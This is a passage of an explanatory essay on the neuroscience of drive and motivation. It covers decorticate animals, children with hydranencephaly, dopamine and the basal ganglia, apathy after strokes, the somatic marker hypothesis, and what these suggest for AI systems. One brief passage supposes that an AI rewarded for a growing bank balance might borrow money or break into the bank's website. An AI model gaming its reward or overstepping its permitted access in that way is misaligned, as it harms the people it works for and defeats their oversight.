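Rats and cats whose cortex has been surgically removed show some of what the lower structures can do without it. Merker relies mainly on neuroscientist Ian Whishaw's 1990 review of the rat experiments. After the rats recovered, a casual observer would have noticed nothing wrong with them in an ordinary cage. They stood, climbed, groomed, swam, played and defended themselves. Both sexes could mate with normal partners, and females that had lost their cortex soon after birth could raise pups to maturity. The rats did as well as intact rats on several learning tests. Cats operated on in infancy moved purposefully, guided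 themselves by sight and touch, and learned to choose between two visual patterns in a T-shaped maze.

The decorticate rats were still impaired in some ways. *What might decorticate rats tell us about the distribution of consciousness?*, a forum post that summarises the same literature, lists poor control of the tongue and jaws, worse care of the young, and difficulty with some complex tasks. The rats also stopped hoarding food and could not reason about locations in the abstract. They quickly learned to avoid an object that gave them shocks, but didn't bury it in sawdust as intact rats do. Whishaw thought this might be a problem with movement rather than understanding.

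The post's author, who claims no expertise, finds the results so surprising that they are hard to trust fully. The author adds that contemporary neuroscientists seldom discuss the experiments, most of which date from the 1960s to the 1980s, but has not seen anyone challenge their accuracy.

If the results are right, an animal can want things, pursue them and find its way to them without a cortex. The results don't show that the hypothalamus and brainstem can learn on their own, because a rat without a cortex still has its basal ganglia and cerebellum, both of which learn. Merker says that some of the surviving behaviour depends on the basal ganglia. The abilities the rats lost, such as hoarding and thinking about places in the abstract, are closer to what office work requires than the ones they kept.

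Adult humans do far worse after severe damage to the cortex on both sides, which usually leaves them in a vegetative state, awake at times but with no sign of awareness. One explanation is that primates rely on the cortex for jobs that the midbrain still does in rats. Another, from Merker, is that such damage also disrupts brainstem circuits that had been receiving signals from the cortex for years.

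### Children born without most of the cortex

Merker looked for better human evidence in hydranencephaly, a rare condition in which most of both cerebral hemispheres is missing at birth and fluid fills the space. It usually follows a severe loss of blood supply to the brain in mid or late pregnancy (Neville, 2003, *Hydranencephaly*). The brainstem, thalamus and cerebellum survive, sometimes with small islands of cortex. The babies can seem normal at first, and doctors may not find the condition for several months. Many die young, but with good care some live for decades.

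In 2003 Merker joined an internet group for the families of these children. He read more than 26,000 of its messages and saved about 1,200 that described the children's behaviour. He also spent a week with five of the families, whose children were between ten months and five years old, and recorded four hours of video.

He found the children awake and often alert. They smiled, laughed and cried at appropriate moments, responded differently to familiar people, and preferred particular toys or tunes. During play, a parent could take a child from smiling to giggling to great excitement. Some children had learned to use a switch to turn on a favourite toy. These observations agreed with a 1999 report by Alan Shewmon and colleagues, who examined four such children and judged each to be conscious.

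The children were also severely disabled. They had cerebral palsy or similar movement problems, many had seizures, and they could not describe their experience. Merker claims only that they had a basic kind of awareness, which related events around them to their needs and actions. He does not credit them with planning or abstract thought.

Critics can object that surviving islands of cortex produced the behaviour. Merker replies that these islands are usually in visual areas and rarely in auditory ones, yet the children generally hear better than they see. This is a good reply for responses to sound, but surviving cortex could still contribute to other behaviour. His sample is a bigger problem. Parents who join a support group and take their children on outings probably have children who do better than average, and affectionate parents may read more into a smile than a stranger would. Aleman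 and Merker (2014), in *Consciousness without cortex*, surveyed more caregivers, but a caregiver survey can't remove these biases.

The fiercest disagreement is about whether the children have experiences. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* calls arguments like Merker's overreaching and defends the consensus that human experience requires the cortex. *Consciousness is more than wakefulness* (2007) makes the milder objection that nothing these children or the rats do seems to require reflection on one's own thoughts. *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?* accepts that the children respond and have preferences, but says it is hard to know whether they have experiences when they can't report them. Whichever view is right, a brain with drives but hardly any cortex has not been shown to reason, which is the point that matters for paid work.

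The opposite case, a person with a healthy cortex and no inborn drives, would be more informative, but no lesion produces it. Damage that removed every drive would have to destroy most of the hypothalamus and brainstem, which would leave the patient dead or in a coma. So we can't learn from brain damage whether a cortex that somehow stayed awake could think without drives. We have to look instead at people in whom particular drives are weak or unusual.

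### Which drives general intelligence needs

Byrnes sorts the possible ingredients of a steering subsystem into three categories. The first contains what a system may need to become generally intelligent. He puts curiosity here, along with a tendency to pay attention to people, language or technology, and some signals that help set up the learning subsystem. The second contains everything else that humans have, including hunger, pain, disgust, awe, and the social instincts behind love, guilt, loyalty and the desire for status. The third contains anything a designer might add, such as a reward for increasing a company's bank balance or inventing a better solar cell.

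Byrnes thinks curiosity may be necessary only early on. An experienced engineer who wants a better solar cell will look for new information because it has helped before, whether or not they enjoy finding things out. A beginner has no such experience. Curiosity alone could also lead nowhere useful, since a learner might spend its life finding ever deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds. Byrnes therefore adds the drive to pay attention to people and what they say.

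It is doubtful whether these ingredients have to be subcortical, even in people. When a reader suggested that curiosity might come from how the cortex and nearby structures are organised, Byrnes answered that he would group the relevant circuits with the brainstem, but that the boundary is somewhat arbitrary. His theory requires a source of reward for learning new things, wherever it is located.

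The third category shows why a drive that makes a system capable isn't necessarily a good one to install. Byrnes expects that rewarding a system for a growing bank balance would work for a while. But once the system was clever enough, it might discover that borrowing money or breaking into the bank's website also raised the balance.

Byrnes argues that social instincts belong in the second category by pointing to people whose social instincts are unusual. He says he has known high-functioning sociopaths who seemed little influenced by guilt or sympathy, yet understood science, language and other people, and carried out elaborate plans. If a machine could do everything such a person can do, we would call it generally intelligent. He makes the same point about autistic people, people with schizophrenia, and SM, a woman who has no working amygdala (a structure involved in fear) and largely lacks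 negative social emotions. The social drives of these people differ greatly, but they all have general intelligence.

This is good evidence that intelligence doesn't require the *typical* set of social instincts at their typical strengths, but weaker evidence that it requires none of them. Byrnes acknowledges that sociopaths have some social instincts, since they are more interested in manipulating people than toys. The groups he lists also lack different things, and intelligence might survive any one of these losses but not all of them together. SM's case supports his argument especially poorly because he assigns the amygdala to the learning subsystem, so her inborn social drives might be intact but poorly connected to what she has learned.

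These people developed their intelligence while growing up among others who talked to them, taught them and corrected them, and most of those others had ordinary social instincts. A child with no interest in people might still learn a great deal from them, but a society made up only of such children might never have developed anything to teach. This matters less for a language model, which learns from what sociable people have already written.

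Byrnes's examples also show that someone can be capable of doing a job but not safe to trust with it. He observes that sociopaths can correctly answer questions about honour and justice without feeling motivated to act on those values. A sociopathic accountant might do the arithmetic well, but the employer would still have good reason to check the accounts.

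## The basal ganglia and dopamine: choosing and starting actions

An animal that wants food still has to start walking towards it and hold back everything else it could do with its legs. The basal ganglia do much of this, with help from the thalamus and dopamine. Damage to the basal ganglia can leave people with most of their intelligence but almost no tendency to use it unless someone asks them to. These patients are probably the closest we can get to observing a healthy cortex without drives, although they lost their motivation only as adults.

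### How the loop releases an action

Suppose someone is typing when the phone rings. The cortex prepares both to go on typing and to reach for the phone. In the standard account, a loop through the basal ganglia settles the competition in four steps:

- The cortex sends signals about both actions, and about the situation, to the striatum.
- The striatum connects to the pallidum, whose output cells fire constantly and inhibit cells in the thalamus. This works as a brake.
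- If the signals in favour of reaching are strong enough, the striatal cells for that action fire and silence the matching output cells in the pallidum.
- The matching cells in the thalamus, now free of inhibition, excite the area of cortex that was preparing the reach, and the hand moves.

Other striatal cells hold back the typing through a longer route that strengthens the brake. Dopamine makes cells on the short route easier to excite and cells on the longer route harder to excite, so it makes action more likely. People with Parkinson's disease, who lose many of their dopamine neurons, move slowly and have trouble starting. Yet some of them can suddenly run in an emergency. *Brain mechanisms underlying automatic and unconscious control of motor action* cites this as a sign that they still have the motor programs but usually can't activate them.

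Several such loops run in parallel, each starting and ending in a different part of the frontal cortex. *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, by the neurologist Michel Habib (2004), uses a scheme with five. The most relevant here is the "limbic loop", which starts in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. It runs through the lower parts of the striatum and pallidum, and also receives signals from the amygdala and hippocampus about what things are worth and what happened before. Because the loops for planning are laid out much like the loop for movement, many neuroscientists think they release thoughts in the same way that the movement loop releases movements. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about movement, because researchers can't directly observe a thought being held back.

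The loop must do more than brake actions. It must also promote them, perhaps by signaling how much an action is worth. The patients described below hardly act at all, and several of them had lost the pallidum on both sides. If the pallidum only inhibited action, this damage should have left them unable to stop acting. Habib adds that surgeons who destroyed parts of the pallidum to treat Parkinson's disease sometimes produced a similar inertia.

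Selecting among options is, on its own, easy in software. The program that runs a language model does it every time it picks the next token. It is harder to build a system that starts work at the right moment and puts in only as much effort as the result justifies.

### The thalamus and its strokes

The thalamus also relays signals unrelated to the basal ganglia. Biesbroek, Verhagen and colleagues (2023) write in *When the central integrator disintegrates* that sensory signals and signals between cortical areas pass through different nuclei, or clusters of cells. The reticular nucleus, a thin sheet of cells around the thalamus, inhibits many of these nuclei and so controls how much gets through. Even the nucleus that relays visual signals changes their strength depending on what the person is attending to.

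The effects of a stroke therefore depend on which thalamic nuclei it destroys. Damage to the visual relay causes partial loss of sight. Damage to the anterior nuclei is more likely to affect memory and word-finding, and damage to the dorsomedial nucleus, which exchanges signals with the prefrontal cortex, can affect planning, memory and motivation together. *Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome* (De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues, 2008) describes a patient with strokes in both thalami and in the right putamen, which is part of the striatum. The patient had trouble with planning and control, produced false memories without meaning to deceive, and had lost much of the ability to start things unprompted. A scan showed reduced blood flow in the basal ganglia and thalamus but not in the cortex.

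Habib retells a more selective case, a 58-year-old travelling salesman who had two small strokes in the dorsomedial nuclei. His memory and abstract reasoning gradually recovered over the following year, but his drive did not. He stayed in bed each morning until someone encouraged him to get up, and once dressed he went back to bed or sat in an armchair all day. He had lost all concern about his business. When anyone asked what he was thinking, he said he had no thoughts.

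### The reward prediction error

Dopamine also helps animals learn which actions are worth starting. The leading theory is that it signals a *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward that had been expected. The formula is

δ = *r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now)

Here *r* is the reward that has just arrived, *V*(now) is the value the learner had given to the situation it is leaving, and *V*(next) is the value of the situation it is entering. As before, γ makes later rewards count for less. If δ is positive, things have turned out better than expected, and the learner raises its old estimate:

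new *V*(now) = old *V*(now) + αδ

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, controls how far the estimate moves each time.

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable moments and one unit of juice follows it. Let α be 0.5, γ be 1, and all values start at zero. *V*(next) is zero when the juice arrives, because nothing follows the juice. On the first trial, the error at the juice is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, which raises the light's value to 0.5. On the second trial, the error is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the value rises to 0.75. The light now also produces an error, because the animal goes from expecting nothing to expecting juice when it comes on. On the fourth trial below, the experimenter withholds the juice.

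| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due | Light's value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 (no juice) | 0.875 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |

With practice, the positive error moves from the juice to the light. If the juice doesn't come, the error is negative at the moment it was due, even though no event marks that moment.

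Wolfram Schultz found this pattern when he recorded from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. The neurons fired in a burst when juice came unexpectedly. After training, they fired at the cue instead, and if the juice didn't come, they briefly stopped firing at the time it was due. Peter Dayan recognised the firing pattern as a signal that AI researchers already used, as Walker recounts in *Memory and the Brain*. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) combined the recordings with the mathematics. So this part of the brain's motivation system had a software counterpart before anyone knew what the neurons were doing.

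The reward *r* still has to come from somewhere else, such as the bodily needs in the previous section's homeostatic model. *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015) describes the error signal as a global message to the striatum and frontal cortex.

### The dispute over what dopamine signals

Most neuroscientists accept that many dopamine neurons respond roughly as the formula predicts, but they disagree about whether prediction error is the best description of the signal and whether dopamine has other functions. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argued in 1998 that dopamine makes an animal *want* a reward, and that wanting is separate from enjoying the reward and learning about it. Rats with almost no dopamine still make the facial movements that normally accompany pleasure when they taste sugar, but they won't go and get it.

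In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues challenged the prediction-error account of learning by proposing that animals learn mainly by working backwards. On their account, dopamine marks an event as important, and the brain then searches its memory for whatever reliably came before it. They reported that dopamine release in mice fitted this account better than the standard formula. Defenders of prediction error have replied that the formula can explain such results under different assumptions about how the brain tracks time and context. Other researchers have found that dopamine rises gradually as an animal nears a goal, or changes just before it moves, and they disagree about whether these changes are prediction errors too.

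For AI, the most important question is whether dopamine is only a teaching signal. A reinforcement learning program needs prediction errors during training, but afterward an engineer can switch off the error calculation and the program will still act as it learned to. If dopamine were only a teaching signal, a trained animal should also keep acting as it learned to for some time without it.

### Mice without dopamine

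Zhou and Palmiter (1995), in *Dopamine-deficient mice are severely hypoactive, adipsic, and aphagic*, disabled a gene that mice need to make both dopamine and noradrenaline. They restored it in the cells that make noradrenaline, so the mice were short only of dopamine. The mice were born in the expected numbers, but within a few weeks they barely moved and stopped eating. Without treatment, these mice starve by about four weeks of age, according to Palmiter (2008), in *Dopamine Signaling in the Dorsal Striatum Is Essential for Motivated Behaviors*.

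Zhou and Palmiter then injected the mice with L-DOPA, which the body converts into dopamine. Within minutes the mice became more active than normal mice and ate more. With continued treatment they grew almost normally. Each dose restores feeding for about ten hours, so researchers can compare the same mouse with and without dopamine.

The mice recovered so quickly that they had little time to learn, which is hard to explain if dopamine only supports learning. They seem to have been able to eat all along but to have lacked something they needed to start. Zhou and Palmiter also found that the dopamine neurons, their connections and most features of the cells they connect to looked normal. The circuits for moving and feeding had developed without dopamine, though the mice needed it to use them properly.

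These mice can also detect that they are short of energy, but they don't act on it. In *A role for dopamine in feeding responses produced by orexigenic agents* (2004), researchers used drugs such as insulin to lower the supply of glucose to the animals' cells. The mice adjusted their blood sugar much as normal mice do, but unlike them, they didn't eat.

A mouse that can hardly move will also eat less, so we can't conclude that the mice lacked only motivation. Later experiments make general weakness less likely to be the full explanation, but they don't completely separate motivation from movement. When researchers used a virus to restore dopamine only to the central part of the upper striatum, on both sides, the mice began to eat again, but their movement also returned to normal.

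### People who start almost nothing

Some people with damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain have a condition that looks similar. Its names include loss of psychic self-activation, auto-activation deficit, psychic akinesia and athymhormia. Laplane and Dubois (2001), in *Auto-Activation Deficit*, define it as a failure of spontaneous mental activity that outside stimulation can reverse. Left alone, the patients do almost nothing, and they typically report that their minds are empty.

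Dominique Laplane's group described the first of these cases in the early 1980s. One patient had reacted to a wasp sting and another had suffered carbon monoxide poisoning. A group in Marseille soon added three more poisoning cases. One of these patients was a 19-year-old woman whose parents left her on a bench in their village square one morning for a short rest. They found her in the same place after sunset. On another day she was badly sunburnt at the beach because she stayed where she was lying after the shade of her umbrella had moved.

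Habib examined two men with tiny strokes in the caudate nucleus, another part of the striatum, on both sides of the brain. The first, a 64-year-old retired police officer, never asked for food, even after more than a day without any. He ate dishes he had once disliked with the same apparent satisfaction as his favourites. He said he felt neither sad nor anxious. He scored in the normal range on most tests of thinking but was moderately impaired on two that depend on the frontal lobes.

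The second patient was a respected university professor of 60 who used to start work at three in the morning. After his strokes he still taught occasionally, as a routine, and went to board meetings but never volunteered a remark. "I have no go", he said. Over seven years of appointments he never began a conversation with his neurologist. He sat in silence until the first question, then answered it briefly and very appropriately. His memory was intact and his general intellectual level was high. But on a card-sorting test, which requires discovering a hidden rule from feedback, he had not found the first rule after 50 attempts.

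That failure is a reason not to describe these patients as having perfect intellects and no motivation. To find a hidden rule, people have to come up with their own guesses, test them and drop the wrong ones. This is much more like research or management than a vocabulary test is. Reports of an empty mind also call for some caution, because a patient who volunteers nothing may not bother to describe a thought. One of Laplane's patients felt compelled to count until he reached a multiple of nine, so at least some of his mental activity started without a prompt.

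Habib notes that outside stimulation sometimes fails, and that when it works, the patient often stops acting as soon as the stimulation ends. The salesman dropped any activity as soon as his relatives and the hospital staff stopped encouraging him. *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy* describes the effect of stimulation as partial and temporary, which is more cautious than Laplane and Dubois's definition.

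This condition lies on a continuum with milder ones. Palmisano, Fasotti and Bertens (2020), in *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury*, describe patients who know what they want to do and can talk about their plans, but can't start. Apathy is also common in Parkinson's disease, but it may have other causes there. Del-Monte, Bayard and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease*, found no good evidence that a failure of self-activation explains it.

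### Rewards that no longer affect behaviour

Laplane and Habib explain differently why someone who can act when asked doesn't act otherwise. Laplane suggested that the damaged basal ganglia no longer activate the frontal cortex. Habib thinks this explanation is too general, because the salesman's reasoning recovered but his drive didn't. He proposes that the limbic loop converts the emotional value of a situation into action, and that it drives the loops for movement and thought. On his account, when the limbic loop is damaged, the other loops still work if someone else prompts the person.

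Schmidt and colleagues (2008) tested a similar idea in *Disconnecting force from money*. They compared 13 patients with damage to the striatum and pallidum on both sides of the brain to 13 unmedicated Parkinson's patients. In one task, the experimenters told participants how hard to squeeze a hand grip. In the other, participants could win different amounts of money, and squeezing harder won them more. The experimenters also measured skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal.

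The patients with basal ganglia damage squeezed about as hard for small sums as for large ones, whereas the Parkinson's patients squeezed harder when more was at stake. Weak hands can't explain this difference, because the two groups responded similarly to instructions. Their skin also responded similarly to the money, which suggests that larger sums still mattered to the patients with basal ganglia damage. In *How the Brain Translates Money into Force* (2007), Pessiglione, Schmidt and colleagues found that healthy volunteers squeezed harder for larger sums even when they couldn't consciously report the amounts.

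The experiment supports Habib's account, but it measured how hard people squeezed after a task had begun, not whether they would have started one themselves. These may be different abilities. In healthy volunteers, *Premovement activity in the mesocortical system links peak force but not initiation* found that money made people act faster and with more force, but the two effects were only weakly related and were associated with activity in different circuits. *Common and Distinct Neural Substrates for Approach- and Avoidance-Motivated Actions* also suggests separate circuits for force and for starting an action, though it calls the idea speculative.

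The case of a man known as KD bears more directly on starting actions. Adam, Leff and colleagues describe him in *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (2013) as an outgoing man of 41 who had strokes in the pallidum on both sides of the brain. His IQ stayed in the normal range and he was not depressed. But he lost his job, and then didn't get round to claiming unemployment benefit. He had loved music, but when he moved to a new flat he never set up his sound system.

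Adam and colleagues gave KD a game in which a light turned from red to amber to green, and he had to move his eyes to a target once it was green. Faster movements paid more, but moving before green cost him ten pence. Eye movements take about a fifth of a second to start, so the only way to win the large prizes was to guess when the light would turn green. Healthy men guessed on 42 per cent of trials, and about half of their guesses were right. KD guessed on only 8 per cent, and most of his guesses were wrong.

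KD began to take chances an hour after a single dose of L-DOPA. By the last hundred trials he was moving early 43 per cent of the time, and over the session his correct guesses outnumbered his errors by about four to one. Practice probably doesn't explain this, because volunteers who repeated the game without the drug hardly changed. A second drug, which acts directly on dopamine receptors, worked better, and KD became less apathetic and more sociable. He is only one patient, but his case shows that a person can have the knowledge and skill to do something but not try because of a chemical shortage of motivation, or something like it.

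### Losing drive and losing reasoning separately

*Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) describes a patient whose drive and reasoning did not recover together, as would be expected if both depended on the same circuits. LD, a 26-year-old kitchen assistant, had damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain after a heroin overdose stopped his circulation. When he woke from a 15-day coma, he did not speak or act unless someone prompted him.

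Three years later he was choosing films to watch and going shopping regularly. He felt more emotion and had started to dream again. His scores for emotional indifference and loss of drive had improved by about 75 per cent since the assessment at 15 months. His thinking had changed far less over the same period:

| Test | Typical score | LD at 15 months | LD at 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-verbal reasoning | 100 | 99 | 92 |
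| Verbal IQ | 100 | 79 | 84 |
| Words recalled without a hint | 39 | 15 | 13 |
| Words produced for a given letter | 16 | 3 | 9 |

LD still needed help to plan anything complicated. The salesman, by contrast, regained his reasoning but not his drive. Riveros and colleagues attribute LD's recovery to the position of his injuries, which were mostly in the upper part of the striatum and spared most of the lower part. They think the upper circuit mainly serves cognition and the lower one motivation.

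We should be careful with this contrast because it depends on a few patients with different injuries. LD's oxygen loss had also affected his white matter and hippocampi, which could account for some of his memory problems. L-DOPA helped KD but not LD. The two kinds of loss also often occur together. *A Case of Bilateral Globus Pallidus Infarction Onset With Mental Disorder* (Li, Chen and Wang, 2026) describes a 45-year-old woman who became mute and passive and lost much of her short-term memory after strokes in the pallidum. Within about two months her memory had returned and she was doing most of her household chores, though she still showed little social initiative.

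### The comparison with a language model

A chatbot also does nothing until someone sends it a prompt, and then it may answer very well. The professor in the neurologist's office seems to be the human equivalent. Both cases show that the ability to answer questions can exist without a tendency to raise them.

The comparison between the professor and a language model is limited because they acquired their abilities differently. The professor had spent decades getting up before dawn to work on problems that interested him. His strokes removed the interest but left what it had helped him learn, so his case can't show that someone could become a professor without ever having been interested in anything. The dopamine-deficient mice are slightly closer to the model because their circuits formed without dopamine, but a feeding circuit is largely inborn, unlike a professor's expertise. A language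 model had no inborn drives at any stage of its training. If it can reason well, that is evidence that learning doesn't need such drives, but the patients' cases don't add to that evidence.

The professor and a model also differ between prompts. The professor was awake, but something had gone wrong with a brain that would normally produce thoughts without being asked. A model that nobody has called isn't running, which is normal for it, and a timer or an incoming email can start it. A simple program can also keep the model going by feeding its output back to it with an instruction to continue, much as relatives had to keep encouraging the salesman. The program doesn't get tired, so it can repeat the instruction for as long as someone pays for the computing.

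A timer can start a check of the accounts every morning, though it can't set how much effort each problem deserves, such as three hours for a strange payment and none for a rounding error. Schmidt's patients could squeeze as hard as instructed but failed to adjust their effort to the stakes. An employee with the same problem would need a manager to set the level of effort for each task, and might not be worth employing. A model needs some learned or programmed way of judging what is worth doing and when to stop, whether or not it resembles the limbic loop. KD lost his job despite having a normal IQ, so an AI system could do well on intelligence tests and still be unable to hold a job.

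## Emotion and bodily feeling in decisions

The professor with damage to his caudate nuclei started almost nothing. Some other people with brain damage do act but make poor choices, even though they do well on intelligence tests. The neurologist Antonio Damasio thinks they have lost the bodily feelings that normally guide decisions. If reasoning fails without such feelings, a system with no body might pass exams and still make poor decisions at work.

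### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio calls these feelings somatic markers ("somatic" means bodily). His hypothesis combines four claims:

- Good and bad experiences change the body. For example, they alter the heartbeat, the gut and how much the skin sweats.
- The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, learns which situations went with which bodily changes.
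- When a similar situation comes up, this region triggers a similar bodily state, and the resulting feeling marks an option as good or bad.
- The markers rule out some options and draw attention to others, so reasoning has only a few left to compare. Without markers, it has too many options and consequences to work through, and decides slowly or badly.

Someone whose business partner once cheated them might feel their stomach tighten when a new partner is vague about the accounts, and might turn down the deal without estimating its profits.

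The survey *Unconscious knowledge* explains that the brain can often use an "as-if body loop", which represents a bodily change without producing it. This makes the somatic marker hypothesis harder to test, because a person whose body doesn't react may still have a marker. It also makes the hypothesis less of an obstacle for AI, since an as-if signal is just activity in a network, although in people the network first learned the signal with a real body.

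Damasio's best-known patient is Elliot, whom he described in his 1994 book *Descartes' Error*. Elliot was in his thirties and doing well at a business firm when he developed a brain tumour. Surgeons removed it along with frontal tissue it had damaged. Afterwards he could still read and understand a client's documents, but he might spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort them by date or by size. He lost his job, put his savings into a venture with a disreputable partner and went bankrupt. He also divorced, remarried and divorced again.

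He scored average or better on tests of intelligence and memory, and he passed the kind of card-sorting test that the professor had failed. When Damasio's group described awkward social situations to him, he thought of plenty of responses and predicted their consequences sensibly, but said he still wouldn't know what to do. He also told Damasio that subjects which used to move him no longer did.

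Elliot's case suggests that part of the cortex has to learn to use emotional signals, and that standard tests can miss the loss of this ability. It doesn't establish that he decided badly because he felt less, since one injury could have caused both problems separately. It also can't show how a cortex would manage without inborn drives, because his damage was in the frontal cortex and his hypothalamus and brainstem were intact.

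### The Iowa Gambling Task

Damasio's colleague Antoine Bechara designed a card game to look for a link between the two. The player draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins money, but some also carry a loss. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, list the payoffs for the first ten cards in each deck:

| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in ten cards | Net result |
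|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, adding up to $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players usually start with the bad decks, A and B, which pay more per card, and gradually move to C and D. Patients with ventromedial damage kept drawing from the bad decks. *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996) measured skin conductance in seven patients with prefrontal damage and in healthy players. Both groups reacted after winning or losing, but only the healthy players began to sweat slightly *before* drawing from a risky deck. In 1997 Bechara's group reported that healthy players began to choose the good decks before they could explain why, and concluded that unconscious markers had guided them.

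In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, Maia and McClelland (2004) objected that the 1997 experiment had asked players only vague questions about what they knew. They gave 20 people the original questions and another 20 a detailed questionnaire, which asked them to rate each deck and estimate what it would pay over ten draws. Players who chose well could usually already say which decks were better, so conscious knowledge may be enough to explain their choices.

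Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that Maia and McClelland had tested only healthy people and hadn't measured skin conductance. They also argued that markers can be conscious, and that emotion helps people act on what they know. Some of their patients had worked out which decks were bad and chose them anyway. This is a fair defence of the hypothesis, but it gives up the most striking evidence for it, that bodily signals seemed to distinguish the bad decks before players knew which they were. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, recorded skin conductance and tested players' knowledge after every ten draws. They found that learning followed players' knowledge of the decks, not a difference in bodily signals.

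The order of the cards suggests another explanation for the patients' choices. Deck B pays $100 eight times before its first loss, so players have to overcome an early preference for it. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the bad decks lost money early on, and patients with ventromedial damage then did as well as healthy players. The patients may have done poorly with the original order because they were slow to change their minds, which would be a problem with learning more than with feeling.

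Healthy players aren't especially far-sighted either. Chiu and colleagues reanalysed Maia and McClelland's data and found that players who answered the original questions drew an average of 27 cards from deck B but only 14 from deck A, though both decks lose the same amount in the long run. Players seem to mind how often they lose as well as how much. About 60 per cent of the draws still came from the good decks, so Chiu and colleagues go too far in suggesting that there may be no far-sighted strategy to explain.

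### Less feedback from the body, and no amygdala

If decisions depend on signals from the body, people who receive fewer of those signals should make worse decisions. In pure autonomic failure, the nerves that control sweating, heart rate and blood pressure degenerate. In 2004, a London group found that patients with this disease played the card game at least as well as healthy people. An earlier study found no clear impairment in people with injuries high in the spinal cord, which block most feeling from the body.

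Defenders of the hypothesis can answer that hormones still reach the brain through the blood, that the vagus nerve bypasses the spinal cord, and that the as-if loop may be enough. These patients had lived for years with normal bodily feedback before they lost it. The results count against the view that a mature brain needs strong bodily signals for each decision, but they don't show how someone who had never had such signals would choose.

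S.M., the woman Byrnes uses as an example, lost a different part of the system when a rare genetic disease destroyed the amygdala on both sides of her brain. Her intelligence is in the normal range, and she has raised three children. She said she hated snakes, but when researchers took her to an exotic pet shop, she held one and kept asking to touch the more dangerous ones. A man once held a knife to her throat in a park, and she walked through the same park the next day.

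S.M. can feel fear, however. In 2013 researchers had her and two other women with similar damage breathe air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide, which makes people feel that they are suffocating, and all three panicked. The brain can evidently produce this panic without the amygdala, so S.M. mostly lacks the link between dangers she can see and the feeling of fear. Knowing that snakes bite doesn't fully make up for this. Still, the harm may be limited to particular kinds of decision. In 1999 Bechara's group found that people with damage to both amygdalae also did badly at the card game.

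### Emotions as a value function

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a case like Elliot's in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He recalled reading about a man who lost all emotion after a stroke or an accident. The man was articulate and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that emotions are something like a value function, the learned estimate of future reward that the prediction-error formula updates.

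He explained the benefit with the example of a model working on a hard maths or programming problem. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the model may take thousands of steps to produce an answer, and it learns nothing until the training program grades that answer. A value function might indicate after a thousand steps that the approach is unpromising, so the model can learn straight away not to take it again. A chess player who loses a piece likewise knows that something went wrong before the game ends.

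The comparison explains much of Elliot's behaviour. He could list options and predict their results, but he couldn't tell which were promising or when another hour of filing was no longer worth it. It also explains why he did well on tests despite these problems, since people taking a test are told which problem to work on and when to stop.

But a value function still needs a source of reward. Sutskever partly allows for this by suggesting that evolution hard-coded how emotions influence the human value function. A value function also normally produces a single number, whereas fear and anger can both signal that a situation is bad but lead to different actions: a frightened person may run, while an angry one may fight. Emotions also change attention, memory and the body, as well as how much an option seems to be worth.

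*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a forum post, expresses doubt that anyone could function with no emotion at all and points out that the injury may have damaged the man's thinking directly. Sutskever was speaking from memory and named no patient, so his account adds nothing to the evidence from Elliot.

Sutskever doesn't claim that AI needs emotions. He told Patel that a model might pick up something equivalent from pretraining, though he wasn't sure. He also said that a value function makes reinforcement learning more efficient, but that developers could get the same results more slowly without one. Patel said one reason developers had made little use of value functions was that the Chinese company DeepSeek had found it hard to judge a half-finished solution, partly because a model can recover from a wrong idea. Sutskever expected deep learning to overcome this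 difficulty.

### Internal embodiment and overconfidence

Damasio also co-wrote the paper by Kadambi and colleagues, published in *Neuron* in April 2026. They define internal embodiment as persistent, and their 2025 preprint proposes that models should track variables such as energy, thermal stress and arousal. These would change over time and affect which outcomes were rewarding for the model. One proposed test would put a model in a simulated world where it sometimes had to rest or look for food even though this interfered with its task.

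UCLA Health's press release *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual 'body'* gives a less biological list: uncertainty, processing load and confidence. A program could track its own confidence without having anything like a body.

In the same release, Marco Iacoboni, a senior author of the paper, says that without internal costs an AI system has "no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors". McNulty (2026), in *Why AI needs a "body" to truly understand the world*, reports that the researchers expect internal embodiment to make models delay answering or seek more information when unsure. This is plausible, but the preprint includes no experiment that compares overconfidence in models with and without internal states. The closest evidence it cites is not about overconfidence. Networks that also learned to predict their own internal activity became more efficient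 and classified images better. Simulated agents helped each other only when the researchers linked their homeostatic states, so that one agent's need affected the other. The models' failures with point-light displays are also not evidence that lacking a body made them overconfident.

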